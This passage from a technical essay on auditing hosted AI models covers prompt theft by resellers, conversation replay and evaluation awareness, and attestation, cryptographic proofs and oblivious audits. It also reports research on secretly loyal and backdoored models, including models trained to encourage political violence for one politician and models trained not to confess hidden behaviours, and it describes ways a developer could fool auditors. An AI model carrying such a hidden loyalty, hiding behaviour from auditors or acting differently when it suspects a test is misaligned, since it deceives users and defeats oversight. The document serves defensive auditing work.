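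Moore also sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which routes led to misuse. Some resellers could read and keep their customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts he sent to its models between July and October. For prompts marked "no data collection" or zero retention, the figure was about two-thirds. Some of these prompts had gone to American hosting companies that resold the laboratory's models. Cybernews reports that one link later appeared in a company's internal chat in China.

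The stolen keys are stronger evidence of wrongdoing than the opened links, because nobody tries a stranger's key by accident, while software might open a link automatically to check it for malware. Even an innocent visit shows where the prompt went, and a visit months later means that somebody kept the prompt.

This is useful for auditing gateways and hosts. A customer who pays an American company to run a model and then sees a laboratory in China open the link has good reason to think the company passed the request on. The link doesn't show which model wrote the answer. An unopened link proves nothing, because a provider can store a prompt for years without opening the links in it. The results also provide little evidence about buying directly from a large developer, which is one of Moore's recommendations.

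OpenRouter removed three providers, which neither it nor Dragos has named, and said the breach did not involve its own systems. According to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*, OpenRouter also withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, until they pass a check. The label had been based mainly on what OpenRouter learned from the providers about their policies. OpenRouter is now adopting Moore's decoys to find out where providers actually send requests.

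### Replaying real conversations

An auditor who has obtained real conversations can also replay them on the audit endpoint and compare each new answer with the one the user received. OpenAI replays conversations to predict how a new model will behave. Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll introduced this method in December 2025 in the blog post *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. A larger study in June 2026 used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations.

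Models rarely take replayed conversations for tests. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 percent of them as evaluations, about the same share as for real traffic. Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. They found such remarks in 27 percent of runs on tests for scheming, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed ones. All three rates are probably too low, since models don't always mention a test they recognise.

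The replays also revealed a fault that nobody had written a test for. GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. OpenAI established only in hindsight that its automated review would have found this behaviour before release, and the behaviour was fairly common. The researchers assumed that their review would catch any new misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in a sample. An auditor needs about five times as many conversations to be 95 percent sure of getting ten cases as to be equally sure of getting one. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than once in 200,000 messages, and a model with a secret loyalty could easily be careful enough to act on it less often than that.

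The study's errors may be its most useful result for someone comparing two endpoints. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse the browser in this way in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, but it did so in 35.2. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own production conversations again. The model and prompts were the same as in production, but the rates still differed, and this difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to run the replays, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed it.

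So even a developer with full access to its own systems and good reason to get the comparison right produced a mismatch that an outside auditor could have mistaken for substitution. An auditor who replays logged conversations should ask the developer to run the audit endpoint on the production software, with the same tools, before making an accusation.

Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than they changed when OpenAI switched to the next one, partly because the company also updated system prompts. An auditor should therefore replay each conversation within a day or two of the original, which requires access to the log while the service is running.

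## Technical means of binding a developer to one model

A developer can also commit in advance to particular weights and a configuration, and give auditors or users a way to check answers against that commitment. This could expose substitutions too rare for statistical tests to catch. Every such method needs the developer's cooperation, and none shows that the committed model is safe or loyal.

| Method | What it proves | Who must cooperate | Cost | What it leaves uncovered |
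|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | Which files the developer committed to | The developer | Minutes of computing | What the servers actually run |
| Hardware attestation | What one machine is running | The developer, the chip maker and the user's software | Perhaps five times normal inference on suitable GPUs | Every other machine |
| Recomputation | That the sampled answers fit the committed model | The developer, and someone trusted to run the weights | A small share of normal computing | Answers outside the log or the sample |
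| Zero-knowledge proof | That one answer came from the committed weights | The developer | About 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens from a mid-sized model | Answers without a proof |
| Oblivious audit | That the developer fixed its answers before it could know which ones counted | The developer and the auditor | Milliseconds per question, plus extra answers | Whether the answers match production |

### A published hash

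The simplest commitment is a hash of the model's files. After testing a model, the auditor computes the hash of its weights and publishes it, so the developer can't later pass off other files as the audited ones. A computer that processes one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes to hash a terabyte of weights.

An outsider with access to the production files, such as a regulator or an embedded evaluator, can check whether they match the hash. The hash alone doesn't show what the servers are running. A mismatch also doesn't indicate how large the change was, because converting the file to another format and training in a secret loyalty both produce a new hash.

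A developer can hash the weights, system prompt, filters and sampling settings separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, as with the log commitments described earlier. When the developer edits the prompt, outsiders can then see that the other components have not changed.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Attestation lets outsiders check the hash of software running on a machine. Some processors can create an enclave, a sealed-off part of the computer with encrypted memory that even the machine's operator normally can't read or alter. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software inside and signs the hash with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare the hash with a published one.

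Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, explains that attestation measures the machine's state at launch, so an attested program that loads the weights afterwards could load any model. Tinfoil therefore publishes a commitment to the weights and binds it to the server, and its customers' software checks on each request that the server is using those weights.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, extend the idea to the audit itself:

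1. The developer loads an encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and scoring code. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement in a public log. The statement links the hash of the model to the hash of the audit and the result.
3. To serve users, a new enclave loads the model, compares its hash with the log and stops if they differ.
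4. The user's software encrypts a question for that enclave. The answer comes back with a signed statement that names the model, the question, the answer and the audit result.

Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a GPU. They report a cost 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but according to their own prices, that figure is for an ordinary processor without an enclave. With the enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 48 times the GPU cost of $0.12. They expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about five times.

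The protocol also has an optional first step, in which an enclave compresses the model and certifies that the small copy came from the large one. The developer can then deploy the large model based on an audit of the small one. However, the certification does not establish that the two models behave the same, and Ferrara's results suggest that they may not.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of the iPhone's AI features on Apple's servers, shows that attestation can work for ordinary consumers. Apple says it publishes the software of every production release in a public log, and that a phone sends its request only to servers that attest to running software in the log. A relay run by another company hides the user's internet address, so Apple would find it hard to direct a chosen person to a special server. Apple designed the system to protect privacy, but auditors could use the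 same kind of check to detect substitution.

Google's Private AI Compute also uses attestation. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the system gives a server credentials only if the server's attestation matches "internal reference values". That can keep a tampered machine out of Google's network, but outsiders can't verify the match because only Google has those values.

### Recomputing a sample of answers

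An auditor can also pick answers at random from a committed log and check whether the committed weights would have produced them. Repeating one answer in 10,000 adds about 0.01 percent to the developer's computing costs. The developer has to keep every input to each answer, including the system prompt, the notes from memory and the random seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). It must also let someone run the weights, probably on an isolated machine on its premises.

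Even with the same random seed, repeated answers won't always be identical because of the small differences in chips and software described earlier, so an auditor who demanded exact matches would accuse honest developers. Instead, the auditor can feed the recorded answer to the committed model and check, token by token, whether the model would have chosen that token or one almost as likely. A few near-ties are normal, but many tokens that the model would hardly ever choose suggest that another model wrote the answer.

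Like any random sample of traffic, this one would probably miss a substitution that affects only the reporters of a single newspaper.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing secret numbers used in it, such as a model's weights. The developer commits to the weights once, then proves for each answer that those weights produce that output from the given input. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves each layer of a model separately, the verifier also compares the commitment with the model's announced identity. Without that comparison, the proof would show only that some set of weights produced the answer.

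Most of a model's computation is large sums of products. A common technique called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of about a billion terms in 30 short rounds. In each round the verifier sends a random number, and a prover with a false total has almost no chance of answering every round correctly. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared beforehand.

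The verifier's work is light, but the prover's is heavy. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers up to about 256 bits wide and must account for every intermediate result. They collected these reported speeds, which are not directly comparable because the hardware and settings differ:

| System | Model | Reported speed |
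|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Up to 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |

The last figure comes from the start-up Attestable's own blog. If it is right, proofs are already fast enough for live chat with a fairly large model. But noze points out that the company calls these alpha results, doesn't name its proof system and hasn't published the total proving time, and that outsiders can't rerun the test. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes real-time proofs for frontier models only as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

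Other estimates are too pessimistic. *DiFR* repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days for commitments. The calculation multiplies the 803 seconds needed to prove one pass through the model by 2,000. But according to Xia and colleagues, those 803 seconds already cover 2,048 tokens, and a single pass over a finished answer can in principle check every token in it. The developer also needs to commit to the weights only once.

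The developer could commit to its log and then prove 3,000 answers that the auditor draws at random, so it wouldn't need to prove every answer. At zkLLM's speed, this would take about 670 hours on one GPU, or less than seven hours on 100. Proofs for a frontier model would take much more GPU time.

The proof may also cover a slightly different model from the one the auditor tested. The provers that Xia and colleagues measured first convert the model to integers or fixed-point numbers, and Attestable rounds the model's matrix multiplications to 8-bit integers. The auditor should therefore test the converted version, and the developer should serve that version to the public.

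Lighter schemes are faster but provide less certainty. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to the intermediate values of its calculation, then reveals those along a chosen path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof of a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and tampering that barely affects the revealed values could go unnoticed.

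### The oblivious audit

The methods above tie answers to weights. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues published in August 2026 ties the developer to its audit answers before it can find out which ones the auditor will read. It has five steps:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The developer answers all of them, puts the answers in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic commitment to the table.
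3. The auditor secretly picks a random subset, which may include canary queries.
4. The auditor reads those answers through private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry without revealing which one.
5. The auditor checks that the answers came from the committed table, then calculates the result of the audit.

The retrieval in step 4 uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. Suppose a table holds the answers 1, 0, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the fourth. The auditor sends the list 0, 0, 0, 1 in encrypted form. The developer multiplies each answer by the encrypted number in the same position and adds the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt, and the developer can't tell which position the auditor chose.

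Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to three datasets: credit-card default records, COMPAS criminal-justice records, and social media posts labelled for hate speech. The models were binary classifiers, which answer only yes or no. The candidate sets contained between 2,778 and 36,450 examples, and the auditor read half of them. They simulated a developer trying to hide half of the gap between two groups.

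In each of the seven settings, the deceiver had to alter about four times as many answers as in an ordinary audit. For men and women in the credit-card data, the number rose from 38 to 152. With 50 canaries, the chance of detection rose from 20 to 36 percent. The best result was for race in COMPAS, where the chance rose from 68 to 90 percent. The worst was for language in the hate-speech data, because one group was very small, and the chance there rose from 1.5 to 2.8 percent.

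The factor of four depends on the comparison's setup. The candidate set was twice as large as the audit set, which doubles the number of alterations. In the calculation, the deceiver also removes the whole gap instead of half of it, to be safer against an unlucky draw, and this doubles the number again.

A less cautious developer could remove only half the gap from the candidate set and pass about half the time. In the credit-card example, this takes about 75 alterations among 13,500 answers, or 0.6 percent. The developer would alter the same share of answers in an ordinary audit, so each canary would be no more likely to catch it under the protocol. Enlarging the candidate set wouldn't change this, because the share would stay the same. However, the protocol does mean that a developer who makes the fewest possible changes can no longer be sure of passing.

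The overhead is small. A 128-kilobyte table holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and one lookup in it takes about a millisecond and eight kilobytes of data. The auditor could make the 18,225 lookups of the largest audit in about 20 seconds. These figures leave out the set-up, and the developer also has to answer two questions for every answer the auditor reads.

To cover free text, the developer would have to commit to several answers per prompt, because a chatbot can answer the same question in many ways. The auditor would then compare these answers statistically with answers from production. This would require a way to score each text and a limit on how much one altered text can change the overall result. The method suits long conversations poorly because the developer has to write the answers before the audit begins, but the auditor's second message depends on the first answer.

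The protocol also doesn't stop a developer from answering every candidate question with a clean model. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows the candidate set can still manipulate its answers. The auditor can catch this only if it knows some of the production service's real answers.

### One honest server

A developer with 1,000 servers could run the audited model on one of them and a version that favours one accounting firm on the other 999. It could then send auditors, and anyone else who asks for proof, to the server with the audited model. The published hash would be correct, the attestation would be genuine, and a zero-knowledge proof from that server would be valid, but the clinic manager's requests would always go to the other servers.

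*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) describes this weakness in an earlier scheme, where the provider supplies evidence only on request. The paper proposes that the provider commit at the time of service, before it knows whether anyone will check. A dishonest provider could still run the advertised model in parallel to produce the commitments. That would eliminate the savings from serving a cheaper model, but a developer with a secretly loyal model might be willing to pay for both.

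With attestation, every user's software should check the server before sending anything, and stop if the check fails. The message must also be readable only inside the attested enclave. In *Attestable Audits*, the enclave creates its own encryption key pair and includes the public key in the attestation. Otherwise, the developer could send the user a genuine attestation from one server and let another server read and answer the message.

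A check that only some users carry out protects only those users. If 5 percent of apps request an attestation, the developer can recognise them by that request, send them to a server running the declared model, and serve the other 95 percent any model it likes. The check therefore has to be on by default in every copy of the app, and business customers need it in their own software.

The developer usually writes the app too, and could give selected users a version without the attestation check. A website makes this easier, because the server sends the code again on each visit. Outsiders should be able to inspect the app and confirm that everyone gets the same version. They can also test whether the app refuses to connect to a server without a valid attestation. amiller's *Is private inference real yet?* describes a client program called hermes that stops using a provider whenever the provider's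 software changes, until a reviewer has approved the new version.

### What the measurement must include

Even if every user reaches an attested server, the answer depends on more than the weights. If the measurement doesn't cover the system prompt, someone can add a sentence favouring one accounting firm, and the enclave will run the audited weights with the altered prompt. A router outside the enclave can also send the question to another model first, or a filter can replace the answer afterwards.

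Selecting among genuine answers is harder to notice. Suppose the audited model recommends a certain firm in 10 percent of its answers. A service that generates up to ten answers and shows the first one naming that firm would recommend it 65 percent of the time. Every answer would come from the right weights and could have a valid proof. The measurement therefore also has to cover how the service sets the random seed and chooses which answer to show.

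The developer can put the router, filters, prompt template and selection code inside the measured software. It can't set stored user memories or search results in advance, but the enclave can sign a hash of everything the model received, so an auditor can later check a saved copy against it. The measurement still wouldn't cover a search engine that prefers one firm's web pages.

Someone also has to read the measured code. In May 2026, amiller found that one group of models on the service redpill ran attested software that let the operator log in to the machine. The user's software couldn't fix this, because the login was part of the software that the attestation correctly described.

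### Trade secrets, updates and chips

Developers may fear that these methods will expose trade secrets. A hash reveals nothing useful about the weights, and zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves are designed to keep them hidden. An auditor can read a secret system prompt under a confidentiality agreement and publish only its hash, though users then have to trust the auditor's description of it. The oblivious audit reveals slightly more than the answers in the audit set, which Godinot and colleagues write are all the auditor learns. Their retrieval step returns a whole encrypted column of the table, so a curious auditor could read the neighbouring answers too.

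Frequent updates are a better objection. ChatGPT ran four configurations in less than a week in April 2025, too quickly for any auditor to have fully examined each one before release. A developer could publish the hash of an urgent fix immediately and have it audited afterwards, and the log would show how long users had an unaudited version. But if the log lists hundreds of builds as valid at once, a match does little to identify which one is running. The attestation should identify the exact build, and the developer should keep few in service at once.

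Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker, who could sign a false statement or be forced to. The problem is worse when the developer makes its own chips. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' hardware, so that people can choose which attestation to trust. They note that a flaw in any one of the chips could then leak the model. Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip maker because they don't depend on honest hardware.

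Physical attacks are harder to defend against. According to noze, Nvidia's documentation for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its enclaves' protections. The audited developer often controls the building and can work on a machine for months without anyone noticing. If it extracted a single chip's signing key, it might be able to sign false attestations for many other servers. Seals, cameras and hosting in another company's data centre would make this more difficult. Auditors should also keep sending questions from undeclared accounts, because forging an attestation doesn't make a different model answer like the audited one.

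## What production sampling can reveal about hidden loyalties

If deep tests on the audit endpoint find no secret loyalty, that result applies to production only if production runs the same model in the same configuration. Matching answers from undeclared accounts can support this, but they can't prove it. If the production model differs from the audited one only when a prompt contains a certain 20-character password, the two will agree on every prompt an auditor is likely to send. Better prompts won't always solve this. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) restates a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that an attacker can use digital signatures to plant a backdoor in any class of model, and that no efficient tester can detect it by querying the model. They also proved that a backdoor can escape testers who see every weight, but only for a much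 simpler kind of model than a chatbot.

### Where a loyalty could sit

| Location | Result of comparing the endpoints | Access that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights that both endpoints share | A match | The model's internals, a copy to retrain, or the training data |
| Production system prompt | A difference on the topics it affects | Undeclared accounts, or the real prompt run on the audit endpoint |
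| A model that only production runs | A difference, if a prompt triggers the loyalty | Undeclared accounts, or attestation of every server |
| Treatment of particular users | A match, unless the auditor's accounts resemble theirs | Those users' accounts or saved conversations |

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, imagine Chinese intelligence poisoning a coding model's training data so that the model inserts security flaws when it recognises American software, but no more often than AI-written code normally contains them. The attackers could also require a second trigger, such as a company name that never comes up in the developer's own tests. Both endpoints would run the same disloyal weights, so an auditor who suspects this should spend the budget on examining the model's internals. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes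 retraining a small part of the model on a fixed set of prompts and answers, which can bring out a hidden behaviour even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. The method worked in controlled settings, but nobody has yet compared it with other audit methods, and a chat account doesn't allow retraining.

*Secretly loyal AIs threat vectors and mitigation strategies* rates a plainly worded loyalty clause in a system prompt as implausible and one concealed in innocent-looking text as much more plausible. Reading the prompt is still worthwhile, because Grok's system prompt in 2025 plainly told it to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump.

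If a developer runs the disloyal model only in production and gives auditors a different one, testing through undeclared accounts can reveal the loyalty only if it activates during the test. Attestation could reveal the substitution even if the loyalty never activates.

A hidden loyalty can target particular users in two ways. The service can select their accounts, so only those users see the disloyal answers. Or the model can infer who is writing from cues in the conversation, which an auditor can test for on either endpoint by posing as a targeted user. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models that respond to such cues, giving only positive feedback to people who appear to be Anthropic researchers and treating everyone else normally.

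### Sample sizes for rare behaviour

If a model behaves disloyally in a fraction p of its answers, the formula used earlier for users' receipts also gives n, the number of independent answers needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The auditor therefore needs about 3,000 answers for a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. Wang and colleagues sent 150 questions to chat pages every three hours. At that rate, one account would take two and a half days to collect the smaller sample and about eight months to collect the larger.

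The formula also gives an upper limit on the rate of disloyal answers when the auditor finds none. After 1,000 clean answers, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 0.3 percent. A service that sends 100 million answers a day could still send up to about 300,000 disloyal ones.

These figures apply only if the auditor recognises every disloyal answer on sight. If the auditor recognises only half, the sample must be twice as large. If no single answer looks suspicious, as with recommendations of an accounting firm, the auditor has to compare rates instead.

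The formula also assumes that p is constant. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a loyalty without a password, in which the model uses its full strategic awareness to pursue a hidden goal all the time. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, a LessWrong post, predicts that such a model would do best to behave well for a long time and act once it had enough power. While the model was behaving well, p could be zero, and a sample of any size would show no sign of the loyalty.

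### Small models loyal to a politician

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with secret loyalties to see whether auditors could detect them. They used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each learned to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, when a user with extreme views wanted to help one particular politician. In many of the 60,237 training conversations, the model refused because the user was not extreme or supported someone else.

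The loyalty activated in about 70 percent of new conversations that met the conditions. It activated in at most 2.5 percent of conversations without an extreme user and 1 percent of conversations about another politician.

On ordinary WildChat conversations, Lamerton and Roger found that the trained models predicted each next token almost exactly as the originals did, with a KL divergence below 0.006 nats. By a rough calculation, someone who had the exact token probabilities of both 7-billion-parameter models could still tell them apart after about 700 tokens, or a page of text. But an auditor who has only the clean model doesn't know what shift to look for, and a legitimate update could easily cause a shift that small.

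The audit had five levels of knowledge:

1. The auditor knows that models can have hidden objectives.
2. The auditor also knows that models can have secret loyalties.
3. The auditor also knows what activates this loyalty, but not whom it serves.
4. The auditor knows whom it serves, but not what activates it.
5. The auditor knows both.

At each level, Lamerton and Roger collected 30 answers with each of five techniques. The first was to ask the model directly about its loyalty, which is the only one an ordinary chat page allows. In the other four, they wrote the beginning of the model's answer, wrote the beginning of a supposedly private scratchpad, had the model continue raw text outside the chat format, or let it write the user's messages as well as its own.

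| Auditor's knowledge | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion | Untrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 to 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 4, the politician | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Level 5, both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of 150 answers that revealed the loyalty. A result of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent.

Repeated attempts can make up for the low success rates at level 4. If 3.3 percent of attempts succeed, an auditor who makes 150 has a better than 99 percent chance of at least one success. Recognising a success is harder, because models under pressure often invent hidden loyalties. Of 106 answers that an AI judge flagged, human review confirmed only 71. The judge's instructions also named the politician, the condition and the behaviour, which a real auditor would not know.

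Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds whole conversations with the model being audited. At levels 1 to 4, its scores barely distinguished trained models from untrained ones. At level 5, human readers saw the loyal behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations with the three main trained models. But they also saw loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of conversations with the smallest untrained model, against 40 percent with its trained version. A weak model may help extremists of every kind, so an auditor needs a comparison before treating a shocking answer as evidence of loyalty.

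Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger trained three more 7-billion-parameter models on data that was 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 percent poisoned, and the loyalty still activated 55 to 65 percent of the time. They then had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each dataset. Among the conversations with the worst rating, five of seven were poisoned in the first dataset, three of five in the second and one of three in the third. Finding one poisoned conversation would justify an investigation. However, other research suggests that attackers can craft poisoned data that looks harmless, and a dishonest developer could give the auditor a clean dataset, just as it could provide a clean model.

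The trained loyalty was narrow and often failed to activate in Petri's conversations, which made it harder to detect. A well-funded attacker could probably train one that activates more reliably.

### Prompts about likely principals

An auditor can raise p by asking about people and organisations that someone might want a model to serve. Suppose the condition that triggers a loyalty arises in one in 100,000 ordinary conversations, and the model then acts on the loyalty 70 percent of the time, as the Qwen models do. An auditor sampling at random would need about 430,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this behaviour. If the auditor guesses well enough that one prompt in 20 meets the condition, about 84 prompts would be enough.

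Each prompt needs a matched control, the same text with a different name. When Lamerton and Roger tested the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge of the loyalty, 18 percent of 50 attempts revealed it for the real politician, compared with 4 to 8 percent for four others. An auditor needs about 110 attempts per name to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 18 percent from 6 percent.

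It is also better to use several names as controls, some similar to the suspected principal and some not, because a loyalty can spread to similar people. When Lamerton and Roger trained one 7-billion-parameter model without the refusals, its loyalty spread to similar politicians. It acted disloyally in 77 percent of conversations about the real principal, nine of 17 about one other politician, and none of 11 about another. An auditor who used only the most similar politician as a control could easily underestimate the loyalty.

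A model may also favour a name for innocent reasons, such as an accounting firm that is better for small clinics. Sending the same names to the audit endpoint helps locate the cause. If production favours the firm by 15 points over its rivals and the audit endpoint favours it by five, the extra ten points come from something in production. If both favour it by 15, the cause is probably in what they share, and the auditor has to find out whether anyone put it there on purpose.

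These prompts are easier to recognise than ordinary ones. A developer can search its logs for questions that differ only in a name, and an executive who made a model loyal to himself need only search for his own. The prompts may also fail to trigger the loyalty, since Lamerton and Roger's activation conditions included evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. To make the prompts less recognisable, auditors can use different accounts for different names and mention each name partway through an ordinary conversation.

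### How well deeper tools work

Proof that the audit endpoint matches the production one is only as useful as the deep tests run on the audit endpoint. *AuditBench* measures how good such tests are. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train each model not to confess, which produced 56 models.

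An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Many automatically generated openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Many automatically generated prompts to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically generated raw texts to continue | 58.0% |
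| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need control over the format of the model's input, which chat pages don't provide, but they don't need to look inside the model. An undeclared account is closest to the first row of the table. The need for input control is another reason to insist on an audit endpoint, even for auditors who will never see the weights.

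The tools that read or alter activations helped with some models. On one model, the investigator found the opposition to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight with a tool that breaks activations down into interpretable features, because those features led it to look at AI policy. With the tool that generates raw texts, it succeeded in 15 of 16. The hardest group of models had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Success on that group averaged 22 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

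These rates could understate how often a real audit would succeed, because Haiku is a small model and often ignored its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the simple version of text continuation, Haiku never used it. The rates could also overstate it, because the investigator knew that every model had a planted behaviour and could guess ten times. The benchmark includes no clean models, so it cannot measure false accusations. At these rates, an auditor with the best tool and a perfect match between the endpoints would still have missed the hidden behaviour 42 percent of the time.

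### The case that the threat is addressable

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is optimistic mainly because every secret loyalty has a specific principal, which gives defenders something to look for. By contrast, a model that becomes misaligned by accident could have almost any goal.

The LessWrong post estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials and the heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if the list includes everyone with access to a leading company's training systems. It describes both numbers as small enough to be tractable. Lamerton and Roger are more pessimistic, because an auditor has to test each principal under each possible activation condition.

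Whether sampling can find a hidden loyalty depends on the number of principals to test and the kind of access. Suppose ten conditions might plausibly trigger the loyalty, and the right pairing of principal and condition produces disloyal answers 18 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for a control. With 25 principals, an auditor who corrects for testing 250 pairings needs about 300 conversations for each, or 74,000 in total. One undeclared account could finish in two months, and ten accounts in under a week. With 2,000 principals, the total is nearly nine million, which would take one account 20 years. An audit endpoint without message limits could handle that many, but it wouldn't reveal a loyalty that exists only in production. Both totals assume that one of the ten conditions triggers the loyalty.

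*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives four more reasons why secret loyalties should be easier to defend against than accidental misalignment:

- Defenders can copy an attacker's method and study the traces it leaves in a model, though the post calls this a weak claim.
- An attacker will probably use AI researchers to plant the loyalty, so the company can monitor the instructions that people give them.
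- One attacker is unlikely to reach every company, so models from different companies can check each other.
- Catching an attacker once makes it much harder for that person to try again.

Monitoring the instructions given to AI systems works best against a rogue employee. But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes leaders within AI projects as the greatest risk, and a chief executive may control both the monitoring and the people who run it.

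Comparing different companies' models is much more useful to outsiders, because they can do it through ordinary accounts. An auditor could ask ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same questions about 25 principals and investigate any model that treats one of them unusually well. Unusual treatment is only a lead, since training differs even among honest companies. Also, according to the post, one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, leaving no comparable model to check its model against.

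The position paper's research agenda, as Forethought summarises it, includes building more models with hidden loyalties and testing existing defences on them. It also recommends that developers test for loyalty to specific principals and restrict access to their training systems, even for executives. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. They also want developers to keep tamper-proof logs and records of where their training data came from. Those records could help an auditor find a loyalty in shared weights.
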